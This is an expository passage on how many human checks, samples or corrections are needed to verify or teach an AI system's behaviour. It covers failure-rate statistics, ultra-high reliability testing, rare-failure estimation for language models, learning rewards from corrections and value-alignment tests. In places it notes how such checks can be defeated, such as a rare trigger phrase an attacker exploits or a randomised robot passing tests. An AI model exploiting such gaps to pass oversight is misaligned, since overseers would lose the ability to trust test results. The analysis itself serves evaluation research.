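Many users don't need what premise 4 requires, because a partial specification is enough. Suppose a user's only requirement is that no unread draft ever goes out. Half of the assistant's possible lists, 524,288 of them, meet this requirement, and one check can confirm that the assistant follows one of them. The user presents a message that has every feature except "draft read". If the assistant holds the message, "draft read" must be on its list.

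If the assistant could follow any rule, meeting the same demand would take 524,288 checks, one for each situation in which the draft is unread. This is half the number needed for full agreement. Asking for less reduces the number of checks by a much larger proportion when the candidate class has a simple structure than when it has none.

An assistant that never sends anything also meets the demand. Jha and Seshia note that when a specification only forbids things, any program that does a subset of what is permitted counts as correct. They add that synthesis tools usually need positive examples to exclude uninteresting programs. A user who wants a useful assistant has to add demands, and each may need its own checks.

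*Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* mentions another relaxation, by Charikar and colleagues, in which the learner may offer a short list of candidates and succeeds if the target is on it. Someone still has to choose from the list. Users can also accept a small rate of mistakes, and random checks can provide evidence that the rate is that low.

A still weaker requirement is that the mistakes stop at some point. No finite number of observations can refute the claim that they will, because the latest mistake might be the last. The encyclopedia considers two similar claims, that all but finitely many swans are white and that all but finitely many are black. If one of these must be true, an observer can still converge in the limit on the true one, for instance by switching sides whenever more than 70% of the swans so far have the other color. As with the ravens, the observer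 will never know that the last switch has happened.

### Machine searchers and correct machines

The argument also applies to automated testers. They too make finitely many checks, and if they see only inputs and outputs, the same wrong candidates remain. A program that tries a billion inputs a second can rule out locks with codes about nine digits longer than a person trying one a second could in the same time, but a lock with a few more digits is beyond the program too. If an automated tester can read the weights or construct proofs, premise 3 is false for it, just as it is for a human with those abilities. People also miss mistakes that these limits would let them find, because they get tired or look in the wrong places.

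The argument also applies to a machine that makes no mistakes. Suppose the mail assistant already follows its user's rule exactly, but the user knows nothing about how it works. After the user has approved its actions in 1,000 different situations, 2^1,047,576 patterns of sends and holds still fit, and all but one are wrong. The same number would remain if the assistant had a fault that those situations didn't reveal, so the number is no evidence of a fault. To judge how likely a fault is, the user would need to know which of the remaining patterns the assistant's design and training make likely.

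## How many checks support a given failure rate

A user who has approved 1,000 of the mail assistant's decisions can't rule out mistakes, but can estimate an upper limit on how common they are. Suppose the 1,000 messages were a random sample of the mail the assistant handles. If it got 1% of that mail wrong, the chance of 1,000 correct decisions would be 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. A failure rate of 1% is therefore very hard to believe, even though an astronomical number of wrong patterns still fit the examples.

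### The zero-failure calculation

Let ε be the failure rate that the user wants to rule out. If the true rate is ε or more, each random check passes with probability at most 1 − ε. The chance that n independent checks all pass is then at most (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn). To keep this chance below a small number δ, the user needs

n ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε

checks without a failure. The user can then say, with confidence 1 − δ, that the failure rate is below ε. For 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) = ln 20, which is about 3.

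| Failure rate to rule out | Clean checks needed at 95% confidence | Time at one minute a check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 500 hours, about three months of full-time work |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 50,000 hours, about 25 working years |

Higher confidence requires relatively few extra checks. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, going from 95% to 99.9% confidence raises the number of checks from 30,000 to 69,000.

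The formula doesn't depend on how many situations the machine can face or how many candidate behaviors there are. An assistant with 100 yes/no features can face too many situations for anyone to check them all, but 500 hours of random checks with no failures would still support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. For small systems, random checking can take more checks than going through every situation. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in a million takes 3 million random checks, while the 20-feature assistant has only 1,048,576 situations.

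A confidence of 95% means that a system with a failure rate of ε or more would pass the test at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean that a system that passes has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below ε, because that chance also depends on how likely such a rate was before the test.

If a user finds one mistake in 30,000 checks, the sample supports only a failure rate below about 1 in 6,300. Supporting a rate below 1 in 10,000 despite one mistake takes about 47,000 checks. The user also has to choose the sample size in advance, because someone who keeps checking until the numbers look good will approve bad systems more often than δ allows.

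### Random checks in place of a "yes"

Most people can't justify a "yes" to an equivalence question, but random checks can replace it. In a method Angluin described, the machine receives randomly drawn inputs with their right answers and checks its proposal against them. Any input the proposal gets wrong serves as the counterexample. If there is none, the machine treats the proposal as accepted.

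The standard is then *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which Valiant introduced in 1984, instead of exact identification of the target. With probability at least 1 − δ, the machine's final behavior differs from the target on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from the same distribution as the samples.

Each new proposal is another chance for a bad behavior to pass by luck, so later proposals need more checks. Yarullin and Obiedkov (2020), in *From Equivalence Queries to PAC Learning*, write Angluin's number of checks for the i-th proposal as

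q_i = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

rounded up. This limits the chance of wrongly accepting the i-th proposal to δ/2^i, and these chances add up to at most δ. Yarullin and Obiedkov prove that a limit of δ/(i(i + 1)) also works, which makes the number of checks grow only with the logarithm of i.

Suppose the mail assistant learns a list of required features and needs all 20 corrections, so it makes 21 proposals. For ε = 1 in 10,000 and δ = 5%, the first proposal takes about 37,000 checks under either formula. The last takes 176,000 under Angluin's formula and 91,000 under the improved one. If every mistake turns up only on the last possible check, the totals are 2.2 million and 1.6 million checks. Even the smaller total is about 13 years of full-time work.

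Accepting a small failure rate can also make a hard problem easy. When the assistant has to find the one message pattern it must hold, unhelpful counterexamples can force about a million corrections. Angluin shows that for a class of this kind, the number of random samples needed for a PAC result grows only in proportion to the number of features. An exception that is common in the user's mail will probably appear in the sample, and a wrong guess about a rare one does little harm.

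An exact method can still use fewer questions than random sampling when it exploits the structure of the problem. Yarullin and Obiedkov compared the two on a data set about animals, where the task was to learn which features imply which others. With ε = 1%, the sampling methods used between about 20,000 and 250,000 questions, while an exact method that stores its counterexamples used 101. On one artificial problem, though, the exact method used 46,674 questions and sampling used about 1,900.

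### Ultra-high reliability

Engineers of safety-critical systems have worked with much smaller failure rates for decades. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that this requirement is not excessive, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

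Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test for a failure probability of 10^−9 in a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in 10^10 hours, so a tester with one copy would wait about 1.14 million years to see one failure, and a tester with 10,000 copies would wait about 114 years. A single failure gives a very rough estimate of the rate, so a reliable estimate would take longer.

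Repairing the software during testing doesn't solve the problem, because frequent faults show up early and each later repair removes a rarer one. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed the first few bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and finding just the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

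Littlewood and Strigini also asked how likely a system is to keep working after a period without failures. For someone who starts with no opinion about its failure rate, they derive

P(no failure for a further time t) = t₀/(t₀ + t)

where t₀ is the failure-free time so far. After 1,000 good hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000. Applied to checks, the formula gives someone who has seen 30,000 clean ones only a 3% chance that the next million will be clean too. A tester can claim more by starting with a strong belief in the system, but then most of the final confidence comes from that belief and needs its own justification.

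Littlewood and Strigini's argument concerns what anyone can know about a system's reliability before it has seen long use. It doesn't rule out very reliable software. They mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that run slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls from over a million years to 1.32 years. This only works if something can judge the answers as fast as the tests produce them. A person who spent one minute on each answer would need about 3,500 working years to judge them all.

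Littlewood and Strigini returned to the debate 20 years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as a failure probability of 10^−4 or 10^−5. The failure rate a tester can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for testing. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but testers then had to ask whether they could trust the program that judges the answers. Littlewood and Strigini also reported that some engineers they respected refused to assign any probabilities to design faults, while others defended certifying systems without proof of 10^−9 on the grounds that such proof is impossible.

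They suggested giving more attention to the *probability of perfection*, the chance that a system has no faults at all. Careful design and formal proof are evidence for this, even when they don't support any particular failure rate. The difference matters for systems in long use, because a 90% chance of perfection is at least a 90% chance that no fault will cause a failure, however long the system runs. If we know only that a system fails less than once in a million uses, it may well fail during ten million.

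According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but acknowledges how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

### When only rare cases are informative

In the zero-failure calculation, every check gives the right answer. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, studies a learner that receives unreliable human comparisons between two actions. There are two possible worlds, which differ only in which action is right in a rare set of hard contexts. Five quantities matter:

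- α is the fraction of contexts that are hard.
- b is how far the comparisons in hard contexts lean away from 50:50. (Gaikwad writes ε for this.)
- γ is the average value lost, over all contexts, by acting as if in the wrong world.
- n is the number of contexts in which the learner can ask for a comparison.
- η is the average loss that the user is willing to accept.

Outside the hard contexts, the comparisons are coin flips and reveal nothing about which world is real. Gaikwad proves that for any learner, the expected loss in the worse of the two worlds is at least

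(γ/4) × e^(−nακ), where κ = 4b × artanh(2b)

The quantity κ measures how much one comparison in a hard context can help tell the worlds apart. Only about αn of the n contexts are hard, so the total information is at most nακ. The learner therefore needs at least ln(γ/4η)/(ακ) comparisons to bring the loss down to η. If hard contexts become ten times rarer, the learner needs ten times as many comparisons.

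Suppose 1% of contexts are hard, comparisons there split 60:40, and the user accepts a loss of γ/100. The learner then needs at least about 4,000 comparisons, or 67 hours of work at one minute each. If only 0.1% of contexts are hard, it needs about 40,000.

Knowing where the hard cases lie removes most of this work. Gaikwad considers a "calibration oracle" that flags every hard context and no others. The learner asks for comparisons only there and follows the majority, which takes

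ln(γ/η)/(2b²)

comparisons. In the example that is about 230, less than four hours of work, and the number stays the same however rare the hard cases are. The learner still has to look through 23,000 contexts to find that many hard ones, but a program can do the looking. An imperfect flag is less useful. If it also marks 5% of the ordinary contexts, only about one flagged context in six is hard, so the human has to make at least six times as many comparisons.

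The calculation fits feedback that is weak but honest, although Gaikwad presents the result as a limit on learning from misleading feedback. In the paper's setup, "send" is right in one world and raters choose it 60% of the time, while "hold" is right in the other and raters choose it only 40% of the time. Raters would therefore say "send" 60% of the time in both worlds, so no number of comparisons could distinguish the two worlds, even with a perfect flag. The 230 comparisons can be enough only if raters lean toward "send" in one world and "hold" in the other. Correcting for misleading feedback requires some other source of information. The theorem also assumes independent contexts and a constant b, and Gaikwad proposes simulations but reports no results from them.

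### How many expert evaluations a workflow needs

Many organizations want to know whether a system fails less often than they can tolerate. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) analyzes a workflow in which one AI writes answers and another scores them. The organization releases answers that score high enough and sends the remaining tasks to experts. Before deployment, experts judge a sample of answers, and the organization uses their judgments to choose the passing score and the number of attempts.

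Cho and Sun prove a lower bound on the number of expert judgments. It applies to any procedure that must release a target share of answers whenever this can be done safely, and must keep the error rate among released answers within the tolerance. If the true error rate is below the tolerance by a margin Δ, the number of judgments has to grow at least in proportion to

(ln(1/δ) + ln(1/η))/Δ²

Here δ is the allowed chance of approving a rule with too many errors, and η is the allowed chance of missing the automation target. Halving the margin between the tolerance and the true error rate roughly quadruples the number of judgments needed. With a tolerance of 5% and δ = η = 5%, the proof gives a minimum of about 330 judgments if the true error rate is 2.5%, 2,350 if it is 4%, and 9,700 if it is 4.5%. For a system that never fails, 60 checks are enough to support a failure rate below 5%.

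The proof uses two situations that differ only in how many of the AI's answers the experts would reject. The AI produces exactly the same answers and scores in both, so only expert judgments, not more runs of the AI, can help determine which situation is real. The pool of tasks is so large that the organization can't reach its target by releasing only answers that experts have already seen.

This is a worst-case result. No procedure can guarantee both safety and automation for every workflow with fewer judgments. A particular workflow may need fewer if the organization already knows something about it, for example that high scores reliably indicate correct answers. Cho and Sun also assume that the workflow stays fixed, that tasks are independent and that an expert's judgment is always right.

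In a test on questions about financial reports, the paper's method automated a growing share of tasks as expert judgments accumulated, rising from 2.5% to 24.2%, with errors in about 1.2% of released answers. Simple rules that relied on consistently high scores either exceeded the 5% error tolerance or automated at most 1.3% of tasks.

### What breaks the guarantee

These guarantees hold only for inputs like those in the sample. If some kinds of input are up to ten times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate can be up to ten times as high. The sample gives no bound for kinds of input that never occurred in testing. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

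A low average failure rate gives little protection against an attacker, who can deliberately change the distribution of messages to cause failures. Suppose the mail assistant wrongly sends any message that contains a certain phrase, which occurs in one message in ten million. The assistant would have a 74% chance of passing 3 million random checks, but someone who discovers the phrase can cause a failure every time.

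Checks made before a correction tested only the earlier version of the system. A repair can also break what worked before, as happened when Gemini revised its regular expressions. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can make software worse by any amount, and that running the new version for a long time seems to be the only way to gain confidence in it. A consistent learner will still get all the earlier examples right, but they are no longer a fair test because it fitted its new behavior to them. If a user wants 30,000 clean checks on the final version, the count restarts from zero after every correction.

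*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) analyzes a developer who tests a system on independent inputs from a fixed deployment distribution and adds safeguards as failures appear. A new failure counts as unseen if the existing safeguards wouldn't address it. The analysis assumes that adding to the list of known failures never turns a seen failure back into an unseen one. This is plausible when the developer adds a filter that blocks one more kind of output, but much less certain when the developer retrains the whole model.

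### Estimating rare failures without waiting for them

Language models answer billions of queries a day. A failure rate of one in a million, which takes 25 working years of manual checking to support, still means 1,000 failures per billion queries. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate rare failures from far fewer runs.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the fact that a model may give many different answers to the same query. A query that produced a safe answer may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. Their forecast has three steps:

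1. For each query in a test set, measure the probability p that the model shows the unwanted behavior.
2. Take the ten highest values, convert each to −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line that relates them to the logarithm of the number of queries.
3. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output among 90,000 queries. In tests of whether models would reveal how to make dangerous substances, 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. Forecasts from a simpler statistical model were too low 72% of the time. Most of these tests tracked the probability of one harmful sentence, so they missed other ways of giving the same information.

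The largest deployments in these experiments were about a thousand times the size of the test set, much smaller than real deployments. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and they don't consider attackers who adapt to the model.

Other methods estimate the probability of a particular rare output. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), an early study, compared several estimators on small models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) targets probabilities between 10^−5 and 10^−9, where ordinary sampling would take too long. It splits a rare event into stages and multiplies their probabilities. For example, if a run must pass nine stages to produce an output, and one in ten of the runs that reach each stage passes it, the output's probability is 10^−9, but each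 stage is easy to observe.

*Importance sampling* makes a failure more common, then corrects the estimate to account for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version. If the unsafe version gives a harmful answer with probability 1 in 10 and the original gives it with probability 1 in 10,000, each time the unsafe version gives that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 10,000 samples to see one such failure on average.

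Sampling can also concentrate on partial answers that seem to be heading toward a failure. The ideal guide would be the exact probability that each partial answer ends in one. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that before the first word, this probability is the number the researcher wants to estimate, so practical methods use a rougher guide. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method, which repeatedly shifts sampling toward the partial answers that seem more likely to fail. It samples only from the original model and needs no extra training, and in the paper's experiments it was more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling.

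These methods save many runs of the model, but someone must first define the failure precisely enough for a program to recognize it. A person checking random outputs can also notice a mistake that nobody had thought to define.

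## How many corrections teach a goal

In the results so far, every correction gives the right output for one input. A machine can also learn what its user is trying to achieve and work out its actions from that. A single correction can then change its behavior in many situations, including kinds of work it has never done.

Suppose an office assistant earns 1 point for each job it finishes without asking for approval and loses w points for each mistake that a client sees, but doesn't know w. It sends a draft that the user hasn't read and that has a 30% chance of containing such a mistake, and the user objects. Sending the draft was worth 1 − 0.3w points on average. The objection implies that this value is negative, so the assistant can conclude that w is more than 3.3. From then on, it asks before doing any job with at least a 30% chance of a visible mistake, whether the job is an email, an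 invoice or a hotel booking. But w could still be 4 or 400. For a job with a 1% chance of a visible mistake, the assistant should go ahead if w is 4 and ask if w is 400.

### Why one task never identifies the reward

A *reward function* assigns a number to each state that the machine and its surroundings can be in. A *policy* specifies an action for each state. A policy's value is the total reward it is expected to produce, with later rewards counting for less, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from a person's behavior, assuming that the person acts optimally.

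A machine can't identify a person's reward function from their behavior in a single task, however long it observes them. Each choice shows only that the person values one option at least as much as another, and infinitely many reward functions satisfy any set of such comparisons. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change any choice. A reward of zero in every state makes all policies optimal, so it fits any behavior.

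In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) have a machine face a series of tasks with the same human. The reward in each task has two parts. The machine knows one part, R, which is the reward for the task itself, such as points for parallel parking. Only the human knows the other, θ*, which stays the same in every task and covers general concerns such as courtesy to other drivers. A car that considered only R might park neatly but box in the cars around it.

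A series of tasks can reveal everything about θ* that affects behavior. Amin and colleagues prove that two reward functions produce the same behavior in every possible task if and only if they differ by the same constant in every state. The constant makes no difference because every policy collects it at every step. A task whose known reward is −θ′ separates any other pair, θ and θ′, because a person with reward θ′ is indifferent among all states, while a person with reward θ still prefers some to others. The known reward provides a fixed scale, as the 1 point for a finished job did in the office example. Since the constant doesn't affect behavior, Amin and colleagues set the reward of one reference state to zero and let the machine learn the rest, which they assume lie between −1 and 1.

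### When the machine chooses the tasks

If the machine can design its own tasks, it can find all the rewards by repeated halving. In every state of each task, the human can either stay forever or move to the reference state, which is worth zero. The human shows which they would choose in every state. If they stay in state s, then the unknown reward θ*(s) plus the task reward R(s) is at least zero, and if they leave, the sum is at most zero. The machine then sets R(s) so that the next demonstration halves the remaining range of θ*(s).

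The number of demonstrations needed to find every reward to within ε is on the order of log(1/ε). For ε = 0.01, seven are enough, since 1/2^7 is less than 0.01. This number doesn't depend on how many states there are, because each demonstration includes a choice in every one of them. But the person giving the demonstrations has to make more choices when there are more states. With 1,000 states besides the reference state, the seven demonstrations contain 7,000 choices.

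### When the world chooses the tasks

Tasks usually come from the user's daily life, not from the machine. Amin and colleagues designed a version of the problem for this case, in which the machine proposes a policy for each task as it comes up. The human objects only if the policy's value is more than ε below the best possible, and then demonstrates an optimal policy. The aim is to limit the number of these corrections, even if an adversary picks the tasks.

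To compare policies, let x list the share of time a policy spends in each state, with later time counting for less. The policy's value is (θ* + R)·x, the sum of each state's reward times its share. Let d be the number of unknown rewards. The machine keeps a d-dimensional ellipsoid that contains every θ* still possible, and acts as if θ* were the ellipsoid's center, c.

Suppose the machine's policy has shares x, and the human objects and demonstrates a policy with shares x*. Two inequalities follow:

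1. (θ* + R)·(x* − x) > ε, because the human's policy is better by more than ε.
2. (c + R)·(x* − x) ≤ 0, because the machine chose the best policy for its own guess.

Subtracting the second from the first cancels R and leaves

(θ* − c)·(x* − x) > ε

So θ* lies on a known side of a flat boundary through the center of the ellipsoid. The machine discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around the half that remains. The new ellipsoid has at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) times the volume of the old one, by a standard result from linear programming.

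The ellipsoid can't go on shrinking forever. For any θ in the discarded half, (θ − c)·(x* − x) is negative, so (θ* − θ)·(x* − x) is more than ε. The entries of x* − x add up to at most 2 in absolute value, so at least one reward in θ must differ from the true one by more than ε/2. The machine therefore never discards a θ that is within ε/2 of the truth in every state. Those rewards include a ball of radius ε/4, while the first ellipsoid is a ball of radius √d. The ratio of their volumes is (4√d/ε)^d, so the number of surprises M satisfies

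M ≤ 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε)

which is on the order of d² log(d/ε). With 20 unknown rewards and ε = 0.01, the limit is about 6,290 surprises.

Amin and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee fewer than on the order of d log(1/ε) surprises. In each phase of their proof, an adversary asks about every state once and sets the known reward so that the two possible answers are about equally likely given everything the machine has learned. The machine gets about half the answers wrong, and each answer halves the remaining range for one reward. There are about d/2 surprises per phase and about log2(1/ε) phases, or roughly 66 surprises in the example.

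Much of the gap between 66 and 6,290 comes from using an ellipsoid. With 20 unknown rewards, each surprise is guaranteed to reduce the ellipsoid's volume by only 2.4%. If the machine instead kept the exact set of possible rewards and acted on its center of mass, each surprise would remove at least 37% of the set, by a theorem Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960. The same argument then gives a limit of 261 surprises, and this limit grows in proportion to d, as the lower bound does. However, finding the exact center of mass of such a set is computationally very hard in high dimensions.

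A machine can stop surprising the human without having learned the goal. If the world keeps repeating one task, the machine can copy the first demonstration forever and still not know the reward. If no possible task could surprise the human, the machine's guess at the reward must be within ε of the truth in every state, but a machine that can't choose its tasks can't make this happen. Until then, the human has to judge the proposed policy in every new task, and the theorem puts no limit on the number of tasks.

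The bound also assumes that the human demonstrates a complete policy. If the human instead shows one example of what they would do from the point where the machine went wrong, chance events make each example unreliable, so the machine must average many examples before it can safely rule out any possible goal. Amin and colleagues prove a limit on mistakes for this case that grows with 1/ε² rather than with log(1/ε), so requiring ten times the accuracy raises the limit about 100-fold.

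### Corrections that give only a direction

Pushing a robot arm to one side is much easier than demonstrating a whole policy for it. *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (Jin, Murphey and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that needs only the direction of a push. The robot plans its movement by minimizing a cost, which is a weighted sum of known features such as the squares of its joint angles. The user has different weights in mind and can't state them, but can see when the arm is moving badly.

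The method assumes that each push, or the average of several, points in a direction that lowers the true cost at least slightly. The slope of the cost in any direction is linear in the unknown weights, so each push gives a linear inequality that the true weights must satisfy. The robot has already minimized the cost under its current weights, so the slope of that cost is zero in every direction, and the boundary of the inequality passes through the current weights. With two weights, the remaining candidates form a polygon, and each correction cuts it along a line through the current weights.

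A cut near the edge of the polygon might remove very little. The robot therefore chooses as its guess the center of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the set of remaining candidates. With r weights, every correction then leaves at most 1 − 1/r of the volume. If the weights start between −R and R, the volume falls below (2ε)^r after at most

K = r ln(R/ε) / (−ln(1 − 1/r))

corrections. For large r this is close to r² ln(R/ε), so it grows with the square of the number of unknowns, as the limit on surprises does. In a simulation of an arm with five weights, R = 4 and ε = 0.1, K was 83.

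Real users needed far fewer corrections. Jin and colleagues had 17 volunteers teach a simulated arm to reach a target without hitting an obstacle, and a simulated quadrotor to fly through a gate and land. The robots had no information about the obstacle or the gate. Each volunteer did five rounds of each task with this method and five with an earlier one that also used the size of each correction, measured by how long the person held down a key.

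| Game | What the robot uses | Successful rounds | Corrections per successful round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | Direction only | 98% | 3.66 |
| Arm | Direction and size | 80% | 11.21 |
| Quadrotor | Direction only | 94% | 3.27 |
| Quadrotor | Direction and size | 82% | 12.20 |

Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to overcorrection. As the robot's movement gets close to the desired one, only small pushes improve it, so a beginner can easily push too far. A push in roughly the right direction remains valid whatever its size, and half of all possible directions qualify.

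The counts of 3.66 and 83 measure different things. A round of the game ended when the arm reached its target safely, and many sets of weights produce a safe movement. The limit of 83 is for shrinking the set of candidate weights to a small volume. A small volume doesn't guarantee accurate weights, because the set can still be long and thin. With two weights and ε = 0.1, the method could stop with a strip of candidates 4 units long and 0.01 wide, and the guess at its center could be off by almost 2.

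### Detecting that no candidate fits

A later method avoids the problem of thin strips by assuming that the user would accept a range of weights. In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a robot learns a safety limit, such as how close it may come to an obstacle, while it pursues a goal it already knows. Each correction gives two inequalities, the first from the direction of the push. The second assumes that people intervene before the robot leaves the region they consider safe, so the robot's plan at that moment must still satisfy the true limit.

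Suppose the acceptable weights include a ball of radius ρ. Valid corrections never remove any of it, so the volume of the candidate set can't fall below the volume of the ball. Each correction leaves at most 1 − 1/r of the candidate set, so the robot must find acceptable weights within

K = ln(τρ^r / V) / ln(1 − 1/r)

corrections, rounded up. Here V is the volume of the initial candidate set, which is a box, and τ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in r dimensions. For a simulated pendulum with two weights, a box measuring 8 by 8 and ρ = 0.02, the formula gives 16. (Xie and colleagues report 17.28, which leaves out the factor τ = π.) In 50 runs with simulated corrections, the method needed about 12 on average. In practice nobody knows ρ, so the developer has to choose a value small enough to be safe, and a smaller value makes K larger.

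If the box contains no acceptable weights, the corrections eventually conflict with everything in it. Xie and colleagues prove that as the corrections continue forever, the candidates shrink to a set of zero volume on the edge of the box. The method therefore reports that probably no candidate fits if the robot's guess is very close to the edge when it reaches the limit on corrections. In a simulation where the true weights lay just outside the box, the method stopped after seven corrections.

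This is weaker than a proof of failure, because the theorem describes the guess after infinitely many corrections, while the test uses the guess after a finite number. The theorem also assumes that acceptable weights exist outside the box. If the robot lacks a feature that the user cares about, there may be no acceptable weights, in which case the guesses need not move toward the edge.

In user studies, 15 people taught a simulated drone to fly through a gate and a simulated arm to reach through a slot. They succeeded in 89.3% of trials in both simulations, with an average of 15.7 corrections for the drone and 16.5 for the arm. The same people also pushed a real arm by hand to teach it to pour water into a sink while moving. They succeeded in 84% of trials, with an average of 6.9 corrections.

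Most failures came from wrong corrections. In one drone trial, the user pressed "up" at the start when the drone needed to go lower, and later corrections couldn't help because the robot had permanently discarded the right weights. Xie and colleagues suggest loosening each inequality slightly or filtering out suspicious corrections, but leave both for future work.

All the drone's targets in the trials were higher than the gate, so the drone usually approached the gate's top edge and users corrected it there. The limit it learned was therefore accurate along the top edge but wrong along the bottom. A drone that had passed every trial could still crash if someone gave it a lower target.

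### Testing whether a robot has the right goal

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) look for a short "driver's test" that checks a robot's goal after it has finished learning. They call a robot aligned if its policy is optimal under the human's reward function. They assume that the robot maximizes some reward function of its own, and that both reward functions are weighted sums of the same k known features.

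Under these assumptions, the tester can turn alignment into a list of inequalities. For each state s, right action a and wrong action b, the robot's weights w′ should satisfy

w′·(Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0

where Φ(s, a) is the expected total of each feature if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows the human's preferred policy. If all the inequalities hold, everything that is optimal for the robot is also optimal for the human. Many of them follow from others, so a computer can usually reduce the list to a few. The number of questions the tester needs depends on what the robot can answer.

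| What the tester asks about | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| The robot's weights | 1 |
| The reward in chosen states | At most k |
| The long-term value of states and actions | At most k(m + 1), if an action can lead to at most m different states |
| Which of two courses of events the robot prefers | Grows with the logarithm of the precision required |

In one small example, a robot crosses an island to reach a goal worth 50 points. It loses 1 point for each ordinary square and 50 for each water square. Two preference questions are enough to verify any rational robot: whether it would rather reach the goal than visit more ordinary squares, and whether it would rather cross ordinary squares than water.

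Watching the robot's actions can't give the same certainty. A robot that chooses its actions partly at random may do the right thing every time during the test and something else afterward. If it acts correctly 99% of the time, it has a 37% chance of passing 100 checks, and no finite number of checks reduces that chance to zero. Assuming that the robot is rational doesn't solve the problem by itself, because a robot with zero reward everywhere is rational whatever it does and could also pass the test by chance. A preference question detects this robot because it has no preference to report.

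If the tester could read the robot's exact probability of taking each action, a finite check would be enough, but it would have to cover every state. Brown and colleagues also tried three shortcuts that check actions in only a few well-chosen states. The best was nearly always right in small grid worlds, but all three can pass a robot that should fail.

These tests require a human who can write down the reward function. For people who can't, Brown and colleagues built tests from their preferences between pairs of simulated car journeys. One test used six questions, selected from 100 that a simulated person had answered, and classified every robot correctly. In a small pilot with real people's preferences, the test was right 72% of the time.

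### Two test worlds for infinitely many tasks

A tester who can build artificial worlds can use two of them to verify a robot for infinitely many tasks at once. The human's rewards are scaled from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. In every intermediate state of both worlds, the robot can either stay there forever or take a gamble. The gamble leads permanently to the best state with some probability and to the worst state otherwise.

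Suppose the human's reward for a state is 0.60. In one world, the gamble has a 59% chance of leading to the best state, so an aligned robot should stay. In another, the chance is 61%, so it should gamble. A robot that does both must value the state between 0.59 and 0.61 on its own scale. If it makes the right choices in every state, its whole reward function is within 0.01 of the human's.

That accuracy limits the harm the robot can do in any other world with the same states and human reward. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, so an error of at most ε(1 − γ)/2 in each state's reward adds up to at most ε/2 over the whole future. The robot may overrate its own policy by ε/2 and underrate the best one by ε/2, so it loses at most ε compared with the best policy. With γ = 0.9, an error of at most 0.01 in each state's reward limits the loss to 0.2.

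Teaching a goal with Amin and colleagues' method takes more demonstrations as the required precision increases, but checking one here takes only two policies at any precision. Two are enough because the tester already knows the right reward for every state as a number, so the robot only has to confirm each number from above and below. Someone who has never put their goals into numbers would first have to work those numbers out.

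The count of two also understates the work. Each test requires the robot's entire policy, so in a world with 1,000 states the tester must look at nearly 2,000 choices. The proof assumes the robot isn't indifferent to everything, since an indifferent robot could also make all the right choices. It also assumes the robot pursues the same reward in these artificial worlds as everywhere else.

### When a mistake can't be corrected

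Counting corrections only makes sense if every mistake is tolerable. A surgical robot can't learn from objections if the first one comes after a patient has died. The alternative is for the machine to ask before acting, but it's unclear whether it could ever stop asking.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a machine that faces T situations in a row. In each one, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which the machine never sees. The product of these probabilities for the actions taken is the chance of getting through all T situations safely. The machine's performance is measured as the mentor's chance of getting through safely minus its own. As T grows, both this difference and the share of situations in which the machine asks for help should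 approach zero.

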